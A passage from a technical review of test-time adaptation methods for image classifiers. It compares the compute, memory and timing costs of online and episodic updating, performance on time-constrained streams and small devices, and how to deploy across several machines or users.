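| AdaContrast, fixed teacher | 10 | 84.1 | 39.5 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 21.8 | 48.8 |

With batches of 64, RDumb had the highest average accuracy of any method in the study, even though its scores include the dips after each reset. Its largest lead was on CCC, where the fixed-teacher version of AdaContrast did worse than new statistics alone. The dips are therefore more a problem for RDumb's steadiness than for its average accuracy. In the interval sweep, accuracy over the first 125 steps after a reset was about 5 points below its later level. Such a drop may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but not when every period of poor predictions matters.

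A drawback of a fixed teacher is that it holds the student close to the trained model. On the long ImageNet-C stream with batches of 64, fixing the teacher lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. Letting the teacher adapt during the first pass through the stream and then freezing it brought accuracy back up to 45.0%, but this requires choosing when to freeze, much like choosing a reset interval.

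With batches of 10, the fixed teacher led RDumb by 2.6 points on average. The objection that one interval cannot suit every stream is stronger here, because if the study kept RDumb's interval at 1,000 steps, the model reset after 10,000 images instead of 64,000. The study also scaled the learning rate down with the batch size, so the parameters could move less than a sixth as far between resets. Running RDumb with an interval of 6,400 steps would restore both the number of images and the distance, and would show how much of the fixed teacher's lead comes from the shorter interval.

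## Compute per prediction

Restoring γ and β takes almost no compute because they make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. RDumb with a reset every 1,000 steps therefore takes about as long per prediction as the same method without resets. Episodic updating takes more compute because it usually runs several gradient steps per batch and needs another forward pass to predict with the updated parameters.

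### Counting passes

Let F be the compute for a forward pass over a batch and G the compute for a backward pass. An online loop that predicts first and then takes one step uses F + G. An episodic loop with K steps and a final prediction uses (K + 1)F + KG. The last column assumes G = 2F, a common rule of thumb for training.

| Procedure | Passes | Cost if G = 2F |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation, or statistics only | F | 1F |
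| Online, 1 step, predict-first | F + G | 3F |
| Episodic, 1 step, re-predict | 2F + G | 4F |
| Episodic, 10 steps, re-predict | 11F + 10G | 31F |
| MEMO, 1 step, 64 altered copies | 65F + 64G | 193F |

In the MEMO row, F and G are the costs for a single image, since MEMO adapts to each image separately.

### Why a few parameters still need a full backward pass

Suppose a frozen layer computes y = Wx, and write δ_y for the gradient of the entropy with respect to y. Ordinary training computes two products at this layer:

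- δ_x = Wᵀδ_y, which passes the gradient back to the layer before
- ∂H/∂W = δ_y xᵀ, which updates the weights

Tent never changes W, so it can skip computing the gradient for W and doesn't need to store x for it. It still has to pass the gradient back through W to reach the scales and shifts in earlier layers. The first normalization layer of a ResNet-50 comes right after the first convolution, so the gradient has to pass through almost the whole network. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this extra computation and suggest that a loss defined on the network's internal features, instead of its predictions, would need less recomputation.

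Each normalization layer must also keep its standardized activations x̄ until the backward pass, because the gradient for γ is the sum of δx̄ over the batch and all positions in the image. These activations take far more memory than the parameters. Niu and colleagues measured 5,675 MB of memory use for Tent on a ResNet-50 with batches of 64, while the network's weights take up about 100 MB. EATA's penalty, which stores an importance value and the trained value for each adapted parameter, added only 9.8 MB.

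Memory use grows with the batch size but not with the number of steps, because each step can discard its activations before the next one starts. Ten episodic steps therefore need about the same peak memory as one online step.

### Measured times

Skipping the weight gradients should bring G closer to F than to 2F, and measurements on a graphics card are consistent with this. Sreeram and colleagues timed Tent on an Nvidia RTX 4080 and on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. The table gives milliseconds per batch. The two episodic columns apply the formula above to their times.

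| Network and device | Unadapted | Tent's update | Update ÷ unadapted | Online total | Episodic, 1 step | Episodic, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, RTX 4080 | 38.7 | 56.1 | 1.4 | 97 | 138 | 1,013 |
| ResNet-18, RTX 4080 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3 | 4.5 | 32 |
| ResNet-18, Raspberry Pi 5 | 487 | 1,331 | 2.7 | 1,818 | 2,304 | 18,662 |

Sreeram and colleagues attribute the higher ratio on the Raspberry Pi to its limited hardware and to less optimized software for computing gradients on CPUs.

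Online Tent on the ResNet-50 returns its prediction after 41 ms, about 2 ms later than the unadapted model, and the update then delays the next batch. If the model instead took one episodic step and then predicted again, the user would wait the full 138 ms.

### Skipping backward passes

EATA also saves compute, because it skips the backward pass for images that its filters reject. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, Niu and colleagues counted an average of 25,150 backward passes per 50,000 images, about half as many as Tent. On Gaussian noise, the entropy filter reduced the count to 26,694, and the filter for similar predictions reduced it further to 19,121.

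The saving depends on the data. On CIFAR-10-C, the filters removed only 18% of the backward passes. They also remove fewer when the corruption is milder. ETA, which is EATA without its penalty, used 31,741 passes at severity 3 and 26,031 at severity 5. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), an extended version of the EATA work, reports 32,524 passes for EATA on a base-sized vision transformer, compared with 72,446 for SAR, which can take two gradients per image.

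Fewer backward passes save less time than the counts suggest. On Gaussian noise, with a Tesla V100 graphics card, Tent took 113 seconds and EATA 102, a saving of 10%. PyTorch, the software library that Niu and colleagues used, computes gradients for the whole batch even when some images have zero weight. They worked around this by running all the images forward once, then running the selected images forward again and backward. With 19,121 selected images, the cost is

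50,000F + 19,121(F + G)

compared with 50,000(F + G) for Tent. If G = F, the ratio is 0.88, close to the measured 0.90. If G = 2F, it is 0.72. A version that reused the first forward pass would do better. In Sreeram and colleagues' tests, ETA took 97.7 ms per batch and Tent 97.1, so the filter saved no time at all, probably because their code computed gradients for the whole batch.

An episodic loop would benefit less from these filters. After a reset there is no running average to compare with, so only the entropy filter can reject images on the first step.

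### When the stream does not wait

The usual benchmarks release each batch only after the method has finished with the last one. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, by Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, instead releases batches as fast as the unadapted model can classify them. If a method takes C times as long as the unadapted model, rounded up to a whole number, it adapts to only one batch in C, and the most recently adapted model classifies the rest without updating.

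The table gives the average error, in per cent, of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5. DDA, Gao and colleagues' method, uses a diffusion model to clean up each image before classifying it.

| Method | C | Stream waits | Stream does not wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 1 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Statistics only | 1 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| EATA | 3 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| SAR | 8 | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| Tent | 3 | 57.3 | 61.6 |
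| SHOT | 3 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| CoTTA | 103 | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| DDA | 810 | 64.4 | 82.0 |
| MEMO | 54 | 76.3 | 81.9 |

EATA stays first, but SAR drops from second to fourth and SHOT rises from fourth to second. Alfarra and colleagues write that mixing test statistics with the stored ones beats SAR under the time limit, but their own results show higher error for the mixed statistics (66.7%) than for SAR (63.4%).

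MEMO's measured slowdown was 54 times, far below the 193 times estimated by counting passes, probably because a graphics card processes 64 copies together much faster than one at a time. MEMO still lost nearly all its benefit because it keeps nothing between images, so the images it had no time to adapt to got the unadapted model's predictions. Tent updated on only a third of the batches but kept 6.9 points of its 11.2-point lead over new normalization statistics alone, because the batches it skipped still used the parameters carried over from earlier updates.

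The same reasoning applies to episodic Tent, which Alfarra and colleagues did not test. If it took 4F of compute, it would adapt to one batch in four, and the other three would get the statistics-only predictions. In TTAB, the episodic step gained 2.0 points on ImageNet-C with help from the labels, so the average gain over all batches would be about 0.5 points. At 31F, the average gain would be less than 0.1 points.

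On a changing stream, having too little time to update on every batch can reduce error. When Alfarra and colleagues ran all the corruptions in sequence without resetting the model, Tent's error was 84.6% if the stream paused for each update and 65.6% if it did not. Tent made fewer updates in the second case, so its parameters had less chance to drift.

The ranking also depends on how fast the data arrives. SAR had lower error than Tent when the stream ran at an eighth of the model's speed or slower, and higher error when it ran at a quarter or faster.

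This protocol assumes that a second copy of the model can make predictions while the main one adapts. In a stricter version with only one copy, batches that arrive during an update get random predictions. In that version, Tent's error was 87.0% and EATA's was 85.3%, both worse than no adaptation. Updating only the normalization statistics still gave an error of 68.5%.

Sreeram and colleagues object to rounding C up, because a method that takes 1.1 times as long as the model then misses as many batches as one that takes twice as long. They instead simulate the stream in milliseconds, with a buffer for one waiting batch, and count every missed batch as wrong. With the stream at full speed, Tent made predictions for 41% of the batches and had an overall accuracy of 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for the unadapted model and 30.8% for updating only the normalization statistics.

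The tests also covered less demanding conditions, including slower streams, penalties for late answers and limits on total adaptation time. CMF, a more recent entropy-based method, had the best accuracy on 10 of the 15 corruptions with unlimited time, but it came first in only 29 of 240 timed tests. ETA was not the most accurate on any corruption with unlimited time, but it came first in 103 of the timed tests. When the stream ran at a quarter of the model's speed, the ranking was almost the same as with no time limit.

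### Small devices

Memory is often a tighter limit than time on small devices. *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (October 2026) measured a base-sized vision transformer with 6-bit weights and activations on a Jetson Orin Nano Super, whose CPU and GPU share 7.31 GiB of memory. Methods that use backpropagation fit in memory only with batches of 16 or fewer, although the study did not test batches of 2, 4 or 8. Gradient-free methods with two forward passes took about twice as long as the unadapted model, and the study's single-pass method took 1.07 times as long.

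*LeanTTA* (2025) tested adaptation methods on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a very small computer. Methods that need large batches crashed the device with two of the networks tested. Where these methods ran, they took seconds per image, and some that used backpropagation took tens of seconds.

Memory increases can also look small. In *BoTTA*, Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025) measured peak memory on a Raspberry Pi 4B. SHOT used only 1.08 times as much as the unadapted model, and T3A, which adjusts only the final classifier and needs no gradient, used 1.05 times as much. These ratios probably include memory the software uses whether or not the model adapts.

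Resetting after every image can take little extra compute if the method doesn't rerun the network. The method in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (2025) uses no gradients and instead searches for a small set of coefficients that adjust the network's features. On a Raspberry Pi 5, the vision transformer's forward pass took 652 ms for one image and the search added 87 ms, or 13%. This is close to what Wang and colleagues had hoped a loss on internal features would achieve.

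Danilowski and colleagues propose adapting occasionally and then freezing the model, since a phone or camera may have spare resources only at certain times. If a device takes one online pass over M images and then classifies N more with frozen parameters, the average cost per image is

F + GM/(M + N)

With G = 2F, M = 8,192 and N = 100,000, this is 1.15F. The device still needs enough images to adapt to the new data. In the *BoTTA* tests, no method improved the model much with a small adaptation set, and Tent helped a vision transformer only with more than 4,096 images.

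Freezing a network with batch normalization after brief adaptation can sharply reduce its accuracy. Sreeram and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 with Tent for one second per corruption, about 18 batches, and then froze it. Accuracy fell from 32.1% on those batches to 0.1% afterwards, because the frozen model used running averages of the normalization statistics computed from too few batches. SHOT-IM, a version of SHOT that kept the training statistics, held its accuracy at 32.2%. A vision transformer has no such averages, and in a similar test on ImageNet-R, one adapted with Tent and then frozen had 59.8% accuracy, compared with 59.5% without adaptation.

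### Several machines and several users

Episodic updating is easier to run on many machines than online updating. Each batch starts from the same trained parameters, so any machine can process any batch in any order. At 4F per batch, four machines can match the throughput of one unadapted model. Online updating has to process batches in sequence because each update starts from the result of the previous one.

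Episodic predictions are also easier to reproduce. To check an old prediction, an operator needs the trained model, the settings, the random seed if the method alters images, and the whole batch that the input arrived in. Results can still differ slightly between machines because of rounding.

To reproduce an online prediction, the operator must either replay every batch since the last reset in the original order or have saved the parameters used for it. Saving them takes little space. A ResNet-50 has 53,120 scales and shifts, which take 0.21 MB, or 0.42 MB with momentum. Saving the parameters and momentum after each of the 782 batches in an ImageNet-C condition would take about 330 MB.

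An online system that runs on several machines also needs a policy for sharing parameter updates, because otherwise each machine adapts to only part of the stream. If 50,000 images with Gaussian noise were split over 24 machines, each would process about 2,080. In Niu and colleagues' tests, online Tent barely outperformed episodic Tent after about that many images, so splitting the stream without sharing updates would lose nearly all the benefit of online updating.

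Alternatively, one machine can do all the updating and regularly send the new parameters to the others. The transfer is small, and the other machines would predict with slightly outdated parameters, much as Tent did on the batches it did not adapt to in Alfarra and colleagues' tests.

Sharing parameters works badly if the machines serve cameras in different conditions. Niu and colleagues mixed all 15 corruptions into one stream at severity 5, and Tent's accuracy fell to 2.3%, compared with 18.0% without adaptation. At severity 3, Tent still raised accuracy by 1.7 points. The test probably overstates the harm from sharing γ and β alone, because the mixed batches also distorted the normalization statistics. Using separate batches for each camera would avoid that distortion.

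A service could instead keep separate parameters for each user. For a million users of a ResNet-50, the parameters and momentum would take about 425 GB. The system would also have to load the right set for each request and process each user's images in order. Many users would send too few images for online updating to outperform episodic updating. But if each batch also contained only one user's images, a hostile user could not affect anyone else's predictions.
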